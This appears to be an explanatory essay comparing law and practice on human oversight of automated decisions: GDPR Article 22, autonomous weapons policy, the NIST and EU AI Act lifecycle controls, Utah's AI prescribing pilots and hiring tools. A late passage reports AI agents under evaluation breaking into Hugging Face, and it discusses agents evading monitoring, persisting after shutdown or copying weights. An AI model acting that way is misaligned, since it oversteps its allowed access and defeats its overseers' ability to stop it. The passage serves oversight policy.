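The AI Act borrowed the word "solely" from data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

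An organisation that relies on an exception must still protect the person's rights. The safeguards may include a right to human intervention, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. Where the exception is contract or consent, Article 22 guarantees that right and the rights to express a view and contest the decision.

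Article 22 therefore requires human involvement at different times in different cases. By default, a person must take part before the decision is made. Under the exceptions, human involvement may come afterwards, and often only if someone requests it. For example, an online lender with its applicants' valid consent could refuse loans automatically and have to involve a loan officer only when an applicant complains. Applicants who don't know they can ask will get no human involvement.

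In guidelines they revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected the literal reading of "solely", under which even a perfunctory human step would take a decision outside the article. Their reading is sensible, but the guidelines are not binding, and the article does not define human involvement.

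### When a credit score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit reference agency involved. A German bank had refused a woman a loan based on a SCHUFA score, according to *SCHUFA case*, a summary by the law firm TLT. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions.

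The Court disagreed. According to Boardman and Lölfing's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, it held that a credit agency itself engages in automated decision-making when it produces a score that lenders rely on heavily to make, carry out or end contracts. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, while SCHUFA would fall outside Article 22.

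Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A lender therefore cannot wait for an applicant to object before complying.

The judgment deals well with human steps that don't affect the outcome. A bank clerk who passes on a refusal that the score has already determined doesn't make the process any less automated. But the test also makes the agency's legal position depend on how banks use its scores. If one bank refuses 98 per cent of applicants with a low score, while officers at another investigate such applicants and lend to a third of them, the same score would probably be an automated decision at the first bank but only preparation for a decision at the second. The agency may not know how heavily a bank relies on its scores, and the Court gave no percentage at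 which reliance becomes heavy.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a wider plan to simplify digital law. Among other things, the new text would have clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Companies wanted this because, on a strict reading, almost no automated decision is necessary. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandoned the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The data protection part of the package was still before the Council and the Parliament in mid-July 2026, as EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported, so the original Article 22 was still in force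 then. The amendments to the AI Act came from a separate proposal.

### How the UK and California define human involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU. The UK regulator's guidance on the old provision, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, gives "no human involvement" as one of the conditions for the restriction to apply. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in the UK with Articles 22A to 22D (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*).

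Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is based on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but it lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

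California's rules on automated decisions, which its privacy agency completed in September 2025, are more exact. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Technology falls outside that definition only if a person knows how to interpret its output, reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have to comply by 1 January 2027.

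| | EU (Article 22) | UK (Articles 22A–22D) | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What human involvement means | No definition in the article; more than a token gesture, in the regulators' view | "Meaningful" involvement in taking the decision, with regard to the use of profiling | Knowledge, actual review and analysis, and authority to change the decision |
| Significant decision without it | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Generally allowed with safeguards; restricted if it uses sensitive data such as health records | Allowed, with prior notice, access to information and usually a right to opt out |
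| Human review afterwards | A right in contract and consent cases | A right | An appeal to a person, which a business may offer in place of the opt-out |

British and Californian law set a stricter standard for human involvement than the text of Article 22 alone, but they place fewer restrictions on organisations that make decisions without it. A British lender can now automate most refusals if it tells applicants and lets them challenge the result before a human. Under the GDPR, it would first need to meet one of the three exceptions. For ordinary personal data, only the EU law treats the absence of human judgement as wrong in itself. The British and Californian laws treat it mainly as a reason to inform people and let them object.

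California's definition is the most useful for an inspector. The reviewer with eight seconds per file may have full authority and excellent training, but she can't have analysed a forty-page application, so her employer fails the test. In Britain, the same conclusion depends on how a regulator or judge interprets "meaningful". None of these laws sets a minimum time per case, limits caseloads or covers incentives. An officer whose manager penalises every departure from the system's recommendation could still formally satisfy California's three conditions.

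### Autonomous weapons and "appropriate" judgement

The decision to kill someone seems to be the strongest case for a fixed human step. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies to weapons with autonomous functions. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Developers must design such systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

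Officials and commentators often describe this as a requirement for a human in the loop, but the department's policy never uses that phrase, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, confirms that the revised directive leaves it out on purpose. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the text, so he is a good source on what its drafters intended, though not a neutral judge of the result. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" and rejects any fixed level of judgement for every context. The appropriate level can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

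Horowitz's examples include the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. It normally fires under an operator's direct control, but she can switch it to an automatic mode if more threats approach than she can handle. Suppose ten missiles arrive over 40 seconds and she needs eight seconds to approve each shot. Under a strict in-the-loop rule, she would approve only five shots, and the other five missiles would get through and could sink the ship.

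Horowitz also imagines an air-to-air missile that searches for its target after launch and cannot be recalled. In his view, the commander who authorises the use of force and the operator who chooses to launch the missile both exercise human judgement. He applies the same reasoning to uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to attack enemy bombers. He considers an autonomous tank a harder case because it would meet a much greater variety of situations and targets. He expects it would need a large degree of human oversight and a narrower mission.

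In these cases a person approves the mission but not each shot. How much judgement goes into that approval depends on how well the commander can foresee what the weapon will do. She can foresee much more about a missile that searches an empty stretch of sea for two minutes than about an aircraft that hunts for six hours near a civilian air route. The directive partly addresses this by requiring systems to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if they can't, to end it or ask the operator for more input. That requirement probably protects more people than the word "appropriate" does, because testers can check whether a weapon stays inside a boundary.

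The directive fixes some human decisions by rule, but they concern the weapon rather than the individual attack. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapon systems before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as missiles are exempt, as are semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", although the military must now notify Congress of any waiver. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects to the waiver and complains that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of judgement is. The complaint is fair, because neither an operator accused of exercising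 too little judgement nor her accuser would have a standard to consult.

The US government did adopt a fixed rule for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human in the loop in all cases for actions critical to the president's decisions on starting and ending the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz accepts this exception because these weapons are uniquely destructive.

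### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public since. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can monitor and correct. It keeps commanders accountable but doesn't require a human in the loop. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked what would prevent the revision from limiting human judgement over the use of force.

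On 10 June, the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify what it involves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let operators supervise them, include ways to intervene or terminate, switch to manual control if they fail, supply adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The bill would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting.

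This list would turn a vague standard into something closer to a fixed rule, and it might catch weapons it wasn't meant to cover. Operators can't intervene after launching Horowitz's missile, so on a literal reading the bill would rule it out, even though part of the reason for building it is to fight where the enemy jams communications. On a looser reading, the operator's power to withhold the launch would satisfy the requirement, which would then add little for this kind of weapon.

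*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should also cover the software that gathers sensor data, chooses targets and assigns drones to them, since the choice to strike increasingly happens there, though it also favours faster adoption of such software. Its reasoning resembles the Court's in SCHUFA. An officer who approves a target from a ranked list may contribute as little as a bank clerk who forwards a refusal, and a rule that applies only to the last step won't cover the earlier stage where the system makes the choice.

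### The argument for fixed rules

The argument for fixing human involvement by rule depends on three premises: that people are owed a human judgement on some decisions, that responsibility for those decisions requires an identifiable person, and that a fixed human step is easier to check than a flexible standard. If all three are true, the law should require the step rather than leave it to anyone's assessment of risk.

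The claim that people are owed a human judgement usually rests on dignity. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, describes Article 22 as protecting the individual from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". But an applicant for a benefit is surely owed the right answer first. Suppose a system alone would wrongly refuse 100 applicants a year, and officials using it would wrongly refuse 140. A rule requiring the officials would then cause 40 more wrongful refusals a year, and it is hard to see how that respects the applicants.

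A defender of the rule can argue that an official can listen. An official may learn that an applicant missed a deadline because the applicant's child was in hospital, which the form had no box for, and take it into account. This is a good argument, but it supports giving a hearing to everyone who wants one more than it supports requiring an official to approve every file. The UK's safeguards would meet that need if people knew about them and the hearings were genuine.

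The case for requiring human judgement before a decision is stronger when a later appeal can't help, as with the victim of a mistaken air strike, than when it can, as with a refused applicant. The objection about accuracy still arises, however. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government has argued that automated target identification and selection can allow more accurate strikes with less risk to civilians. This is more plausible for aiming than for choosing targets, because a precise strike can still hit the wrong vehicle. Tests in conditions like those of the actual war are needed to show whether a system can tell the right target from the wrong one.

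Someone should be responsible for an AI system's decisions, because if nobody in particular decided to refuse a loan or attack a convoy, it is difficult to blame, question or retrain anyone. But the responsible person need not be the one who approves each output. Horowitz holds the commander responsible for a mission, and a court can hold a company responsible for its lending system. A named reviewer with the time and power to refuse an output will take more care, because individuals fear for their reputations while companies can absorb fines. Without that time and power, she can be blamed for harm she could not have prevented. The responsible person should be whoever had real control, and for a high-volume system that is more likely to be the manager who decided how to deploy it.

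The premise that fixed rules are easier to check is the strongest of the three, at least for catching cases where a human step is missing entirely. An inspector who finds one name in the stadium's log where the rule requires two has proved a breach. To show that oversight was not "commensurate" with risk, she would need to argue about error rates, context and alternatives, probably against the provider's experts.

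The same simplicity makes a fixed step easy to fake or to perform without thinking. Legislators can add words such as "meaningful" to the rule, but an inspector then has to judge the quality of the involvement, and the fixed rule was meant to avoid arguments of that kind. California's definition loses less certainty than most because each of its conditions leaves some evidence. A regulator could ask a lender for its training records, the log of which files an officer opened and for how long, and examples of recommendations the officer changed.

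## Oversight and intervention at each stage of the lifecycle

People can intervene in an AI system when deciding whether to build it, when judging whether it is ready for release, while it is in use, and when retiring it. A loan officer who changes a system's recommendation, for example, intervenes while it is in use. The table matches the main interventions to provisions of the NIST framework and the EU AI Act.

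| Stage | Intervention | NIST framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Refuse to build | Go/no-go decision after Map | Bans on a few uses; otherwise the provider's choice |
| Testing | Hold back release | MEASURE 2.6, MANAGE 1.1 | Conformity assessment before sale |
| Use | Override an output | MANAGE 4.1 | Article 14(4)(d) |
| Use | Stop the system | MANAGE 2.4 | Article 14(4)(e); suspension by the deployer under Article 26 |
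| Use, across all customers | Withdraw the system | MANAGE 2.4, MANAGE 4.1 | Article 20, with monitoring under Article 72 |
| Retirement | Retire the system | GOVERN 1.7, MANAGE 4.1 | No specific duty, but rules on keeping records |

### Refusing to build and holding back release

NIST expects an organisation that has completed the Map function to know enough about a system's likely effects for "an initial go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy it. Suppose a lender plans its own screening system and finds that its records include very few self-employed applicants, so it can't estimate how often the system would wrongly refuse them. It can drop the plan, or limit the system to employees and have its loan officers assess self-employed applicants. Either choice is easy at this stage because the lender hasn't yet promised the system to anyone or given the officers other work.

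The lender also knows least at this point. NIST therefore tells organisations to keep applying the Map function as risks and contexts change, so a decision to go ahead is provisional. But a project that has used up two years and most of its budget is much harder to cancel than a plan, so a lender with doubts would do well to write down at the start which test results would make it stop.

The next opportunity to intervene is before release. Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should go ahead. MEASURE 2.6 adds that the system should be able to "fail safely", and it includes response times for failures among the safety metrics. A provider could measure those times by planting a fault in a trial system and timing how long staff take to notice it and stop the system. If they take four hours and the system decides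 50 applications an hour, it will make 200 decisions before they stop it. The provider could then delay the release until the staff are faster or the alarms are better.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system. For credit scoring and most other uses listed in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The organisation that stands to earn money from releasing the system therefore decides whether to hold it back, much as it does under NIST's framework, but under the Act a provider that releases a non-compliant system breaks the law.

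### Overriding an output and stopping the system

Once a system is in use, the mildest intervention is to override a single output. Article 14 covers this, as does MANAGE 4.1, where NIST includes "appeal and override" in a plan for monitoring a system after deployment. Appeals belong in such a plan because they provide information as well as a remedy. For example, a lender that records appeals may notice that a third come from one district. However, a low number of appeals is not reliable evidence that a system is working well, because people who lack the time or confidence to complain don't appear in the records.

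An override corrects one decision. If a loan officer finds six creditworthy applicants from the same district among the morning's refusals, she can reverse all six, but until somebody stops the system, it will go on refusing others whose files she never opens. Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation has mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. On a natural reading, superseding the system means replacing its decisions with officers' decisions, disengaging it means letting it produce scores that no longer affect anyone, and deactivating it means switching it off. Disengaging will often be the best choice for a screening system, because engineers can study the fault on live applications without harming the applicants.

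The condition in MANAGE 2.4 is too narrow. If a lender builds a system to reject anyone who has ever missed a payment, and it does so, the system is consistent with its intended use however unfair the results are. Under the better test in Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers must suspend use if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

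Under MANAGE 2.4, the organisation also assigns responsibility for these steps and makes sure that people understand it. An officer who notices the six refusals late on a Friday needs to know whether she may stop the system herself. If only a director may stop it and the director can't be reached until Monday, the system will keep refusing people all weekend.

### Why stopping can be hard

The stop button or similar procedure in Article 14 must let a system "come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission edition). The safe state depends on what the system was doing. A lender can usually leave applications in a queue overnight. An insulin pump that stops leaves the patient without insulin, so its safe state may be a low fixed dose and a loud alarm. An AI agent that moves money could halt after debiting one account but before crediting the other. Its developers can prevent this by grouping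 actions so that each group either finishes or leaves everything as it was, but they have to build this in before anyone needs to stop the agent.

Stopping a system also doesn't undo what it has already done. An officer can reverse a refusal, but nobody can unsend an email containing a customer's medical history. One easy remedy is to delay the system's actions. If it prepares refusal letters during the day and sends them at six in the evening, officers have several hours to override a refusal before the letter goes out. Requiring approval before irreversible steps has a similar effect, though a person must act every time.

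An organization can gradually become so dependent on an AI system that it hesitates to stop it, even when the shutdown mechanism still works. Suppose a lender receives 40 applications a working day and once had eight officers who each assessed five. After buying a screening system, it kept two of them. If it stops the system, the two officers can handle ten applications a day, and after four weeks 600 applicants are waiting. A director who only suspects a fault will hesitate to cause that backlog, and the hesitation will grow as the remaining officers forget how to assess a file from scratch. NIST's GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency processes for failures in high-risk third-party systems. For this lender, a useful one would be to run without the system for a day every few months and see what happens.

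Speed is the hardest of these difficulties to solve by adding staff. If an agent wrongly edits two customer records a second and an employee stops it ten minutes after the first error, it has damaged 1,200 records. During Knight Capital's trading failure in 2012, each minute of delay cost nearly $10 million on average. Hasty intervention can also increase the damage. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new software from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the losses worse.

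For fast systems, the stop has to be at least partly automatic. People decide in advance which events should trigger it, such as more than 20 edits in a minute, and software carries out the decision. An automatic stop will sometimes halt a system that was working properly, which is acceptable for a record-keeping agent but could be disastrous for equipment that keeps a patient alive.

### Withdrawing and retiring a system

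Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, because a provider can notice faults that a single customer would miss. A lender that finds three odd refusals a month may put them down to chance, but a provider with 300 such customers could see 900 and recognise a fault in the product. If a provider has reason to think that a system doesn't comply with the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate, and to inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers.

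In the Act, "withdrawal" means only preventing further supply of a system already in the supply chain. Getting the system back from deployers, or disabling it for them, is a "recall". A provider that only withdrew the system would leave the 300 lenders free to keep using the faulty software, although the suspension duty in Article 26 might then apply to them. If the software runs on the provider's own servers, a recall can take effect everywhere within minutes, which helps if the fault is serious but leaves all 300 lenders with a backlog at the same time.

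Both texts give retirement the least attention. GOVERN 1.7 calls for processes to decommission systems safely and "in a manner that does not increase risks". Decommissioning can increase risks if people forget what else relies on the system. If the lender's fraud team has been using the credit scores for its own checks, those checks may fail without anyone noticing. This is a good reason to keep the inventory of systems that GOVERN 1.6 describes.

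A system's decisions can also continue to affect people after it is retired. A loan applicant whom it wrongly refused may complain after the lender has switched it off, and someone then has to reconstruct what happened. The AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, but automatic logs must be kept for at least six months. If the applicant complains in the seventh month, the lender may be able to explain how the system worked in general but have no record of how it handled her application.

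### Utah's prescribing pilot

Release can also be gradual, with less human oversight as evidence accumulates. In a Utah pilot that runs until 5 October 2027, an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne, and physicians' review loosens in three stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system serves adults and excludes severe acne. It chooses among preapproved topical treatments using facial images and structured clinical data.

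| Patients | What a physician does | What the physician can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | Any error she notices, before it has an effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them | Any error she notices, usually within about a day |
| After that | Reviews a sample every week | Errors in the sample, and patterns that it reveals |

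The physician thus starts in the loop and later moves onto the loop. This order is sensible for acne cream, because the wrong cream will usually irritate the skin only until the patient stops using it, and a correction the next day comes early enough. It would be reckless for insulin, because a wrong dose could cause serious harm before the next day's correction.

Before the physician stops approving every prescription, somebody should know how often the system makes a serious error, and 100 patients give only a rough estimate. A system with a 3 per cent serious error rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 patients without one, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Completing the first stage without a serious error therefore rules out rates much above 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. At a 3 per cent rate, about 12 of the next 400 patients would get a seriously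 wrong prescription. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations in real cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the disagreements were. Some may have been harmless, since two dermatologists may prefer different creams for the same patient when either would be safe. Automation bias could also have raised the figure if the clinicians saw the system's recommendation before making up their minds. In the first stage, Nolla could ask the physician to choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice, which would add little work for 100 patients.

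In another Utah pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs that patients already take. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion can reduce physician review only if the system meets set thresholds. Physicians review each of the first 250 requests before renewal, and the pilot moves to the next stage only if they agree with the system more than 98 per cent of the time. They review the next 1,000 after renewal, and the threshold rises to 99 per cent. If the system meets that threshold too, physicians review only a random sample each month. The system must also hand a case to a clinician immediately if, for instance, it detects suicidality or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

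Legion can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first 250 cases. A system with a true agreement rate of 96 per cent would have about a 3 per cent chance of meeting that condition, so the threshold excludes weak systems. The threshold would probably be too strict for acne, because choosing a treatment leaves more room for reasonable disagreement than renewing one.

Even for renewals, a high agreement threshold can be the wrong measure. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in a small sample, physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommendations from Doctronic, the first company in the programme. This is lower than Legion's 98 per cent, but slides from the State of Utah on Doctronic's early data state that clinicians agreed with the system as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved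 mild risk. If doctors agree with each other only nine times in ten, a system can't reach 98 per cent except by luck or because the reviewers defer to it. It would be better to count the disagreements that could have harmed a patient, as judged by a physician who doesn't know which choice came from the AI.

The move to weekly samples needs different evidence, because errors that the physician would have caught within a day can now go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose the system issues 200 prescriptions a week, one of them seriously wrong, and the physician reads 20 at random. She has a 10 per cent chance each week of seeing the bad one, so she would take ten weeks on average to find one, with ten patients affected by then. If a fault raised the number to five a week, her weekly chance of seeing at least one would still be only about 41 per cent. Complaints from patients and queries from pharmacists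 might well reveal the fault sooner, and Nolla should have to show that these reports reach someone who can stop the system.

Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so if 500 people sign up within three weeks, the system could reach the last stage before anyone knows whether the first 100 patients got better. Setting a minimum period for each stage would solve this, as would requiring follow-up results from the first group before the last step. Reviewing prescriptions also misses people who didn't get one, including any the system wrongly turned away, so a physician should review a sample of those cases too.

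It should be possible to tighten review again after loosening it. A new version of the model, or a new drug on the list, makes the earlier evidence less relevant and is a good reason to return to approving every prescription for a while. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company's proposal binding, including its safety protocol, and requires all parties to sign any amendment. Nolla therefore can't loosen the protocol by itself, but the state also needs Nolla's signature to tighten it by amendment. The agreement also prohibits Nolla from excluding liability in its terms of service for physical harm from the system's outputs, which gives the company another reason for care.

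It is less clear who can stop a pilot than who can start one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can't grant an agreement alone and must work with the agency that regulates the industry. In April 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) defended the programme, citing its vetting with practising specialists and its strict monitoring. About seven months after it began, the pilot was still running, with a practitioner authorising every renewal. This precaution partly addresses the safety concern, but a board that can only recommend a suspension has no power to intervene, however well its members understand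 the risks.

Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, considers the staged physician review in the Doctronic pilot a meaningful safeguard. In ASCO AI in Oncology, the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal review before the pilot started, since a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. If it did, Utah would not have had sole authority over the release decision that came before its stages.

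### Before anyone uses the system

Utah's physicians oversee a system that patients already use. Article 14 of the AI Act likewise covers only the period when a system is in use, so an engineer who watches an AI agent during training does not count as an overseer under it. NIST, by contrast, wants risk management to continue throughout the lifecycle. The risk management process in Article 9 of the Act also covers the whole lifecycle, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models must address systemic risks that stem from development. But the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

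Rules that begin with deployment leave a gap during development and testing. This gap hardly matters for a credit-screening system, because a faulty model can't deny anyone credit before it is deployed. It matters more for agents that can act through tools, because they can cause harm while being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Rules that begin with deployment would have applied too late to prevent it.

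In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency addressed these earlier stages. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that these agents especially include models not yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards.

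| Stage of incident management | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; mitigate and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; inform the public |

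The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or to ensure human oversight. An agent that gets around its monitoring has therefore caused an incident even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The NSA's announcement (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. The broader definition is more useful during testing, which is meant to find failures before they affect the outside world. For the same reason, the agencies also define a near-miss, an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one.

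"Uninstructed" excludes cases in which an attacker instructed the agent, for example through text hidden in a web page it reads. This exclusion makes sense for finding the cause, since an attack needs a different remedy from an agent that exceeds its task unprompted. But staff may not know the cause for days, and they need to stop the agent in the first ten minutes either way.

Several of the practices make it easier to stop an agent. The organisation gives agents only the access they need, and uses single-use infrastructure where possible, so that shutting an agent down disrupts little else. It also looks for ways an agent could persist after a shutdown, including channels through which it could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because stopping one copy does little good if another is running elsewhere. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise organisations to assume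 that agents will often find and exploit security weaknesses, an assumption a lender has never needed to make about a screening system that stays within its software by default.

The agencies recommend mechanisms to block, contain or terminate agents rapidly, a written policy that specifies the response to defined scenarios, and infrastructure that enforces the policy automatically. People still decide when an agent must stop, but they decide in advance and in general terms, so anticipating problems matters more than reacting quickly. The agencies also recommend drills and simulations, which can reveal scenarios the policy has missed.

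The recovery practice says that the organisation should verify and strengthen containment before it lets agents resume, which amounts to a new go/no-go decision in the middle of development. A voluntary practice is probably weakest here, because a company that has paused an expensive training run loses money and falls behind its competitors every day, and it is free to decide that containment is good enough.

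Responsibilities are also unsettled when several organisations share an agent. A bank that notices strange behaviour can cut off the agent's access to its accounts, but only the provider can see whether the same thing is happening at other banks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that need more work. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

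## How organisations put the requirements into practice

Most oversight provisions are a sentence or two long. To put one into practice, an organisation has to decide who reviews a system's output, what they see, how long they have, what they may change, whom they turn to if something looks wrong, and what to log. The frameworks cover only some of these decisions.

### A plan for screening job applicants

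Suppose an employer receives 12,000 job applications a year and buys a tool that scores each one and recommends interviewing or rejecting the applicant. It recommends rejecting three applicants in four. The EU AI Act classifies recruitment as high-risk. In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening in federal hiring is "high-impact", a class with its own minimum safeguards. The table compares a short, invented oversight plan with these two texts, though an employer would normally be subject to only one of them.

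| | The plan | What the texts settle | What the employer must invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Two recruiters who don't report to the manager with the vacancy | AI Act: competence, training, authority and support. M-25-21: periodic training specific to the system | How many reviewers, and whom they report to |
| What they see | The application first, then the score and the main reasons for it | AI Act: overseers can interpret the output | The order and the screen layout |
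| How long they have | Six minutes for each proposed rejection, and at most 40 files a day each | Nothing | The time and the daily limit |
| What they may change | Either recruiter can reverse a rejection or pause the tool without asking anyone | AI Act: overseers can override the output and halt the system | Whether an override needs a reason or a second signature |
| Whom they turn to | The head of recruitment, on the same day, after five similar errors in a week | AI Act: suspend use if the tool may endanger rights. M-25-21: stop using a non-compliant tool | The trigger, the person and the deadline |
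| What the employer logs | The tool's proposal, the recruiter's view before and after seeing it, and the time spent | AI Act: automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Any record of the recruiter's own judgement |
| What applicants can do | Ask another recruiter for a fresh review within ten working days | M-25-21: timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | The deadline and the reviewer |

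Neither text covers review time or caseloads, although these largely determine whether reviewers can use their powers. Reviewing 9,000 proposed rejections a year at six minutes each takes 900 hours. In a month with 21 working days, the two recruiters can review 1,680 files, which is usually more than enough. But if 3,000 applications arrive in January, the tool proposes 2,250 rejections and 570 are still waiting at the end of the month. The recruiters could clear them by cutting each review to about four and a half minutes, and under pressure they probably would, without anyone having decided that this was long enough. The plan should therefore specify that rejection letters wait for review, because a wrong rejection can lose somebody a job, which is worse than the annoyance of a late one.

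The recruiters see the application before the score so that they form their own view first. This order also lets the employer see how often they disagree with the tool and how often they then defer to it. At a June 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) stressed that users need guidance and training to know when to override a recommendation. The employer could train its recruiters on real applications that the tool scored wrongly. Audits can help find these, but only for the kinds of error they measure. Givens pointed out that New York City requires audits of hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity and sex but not disability, because disability discrimination was supposedly too hard to measure.

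The plan has a gap, because nobody reviews the applicants the tool proposes to interview. In autumn 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was hiring 10,000 officers and used an AI tool to pick out recruits with police experience. Experienced recruits took four weeks of training online, while others took an eight-week course in person. NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026), citing two law enforcement officials, reports that an AI error sent many recruits into the field without proper training. According to The Independent, the tool assigned everyone with the word "officer" in their résumé to the shorter training, including people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1343* (2026) notes that ICE reportedly found the error, reviewed the résumés by hand and reassigned the recruits.

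A review of unfavourable decisions would have missed this error, because the tool had treated these recruits too generously. But if a third of the recruits in the shorter training had no police experience, someone who read ten of their résumés, chosen at random, would have had a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one such recruit. The employer could add 25 randomly chosen proposed interviews a month to its plan, which would take only 30 more hours of work a year.

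### M-25-21 and its exits

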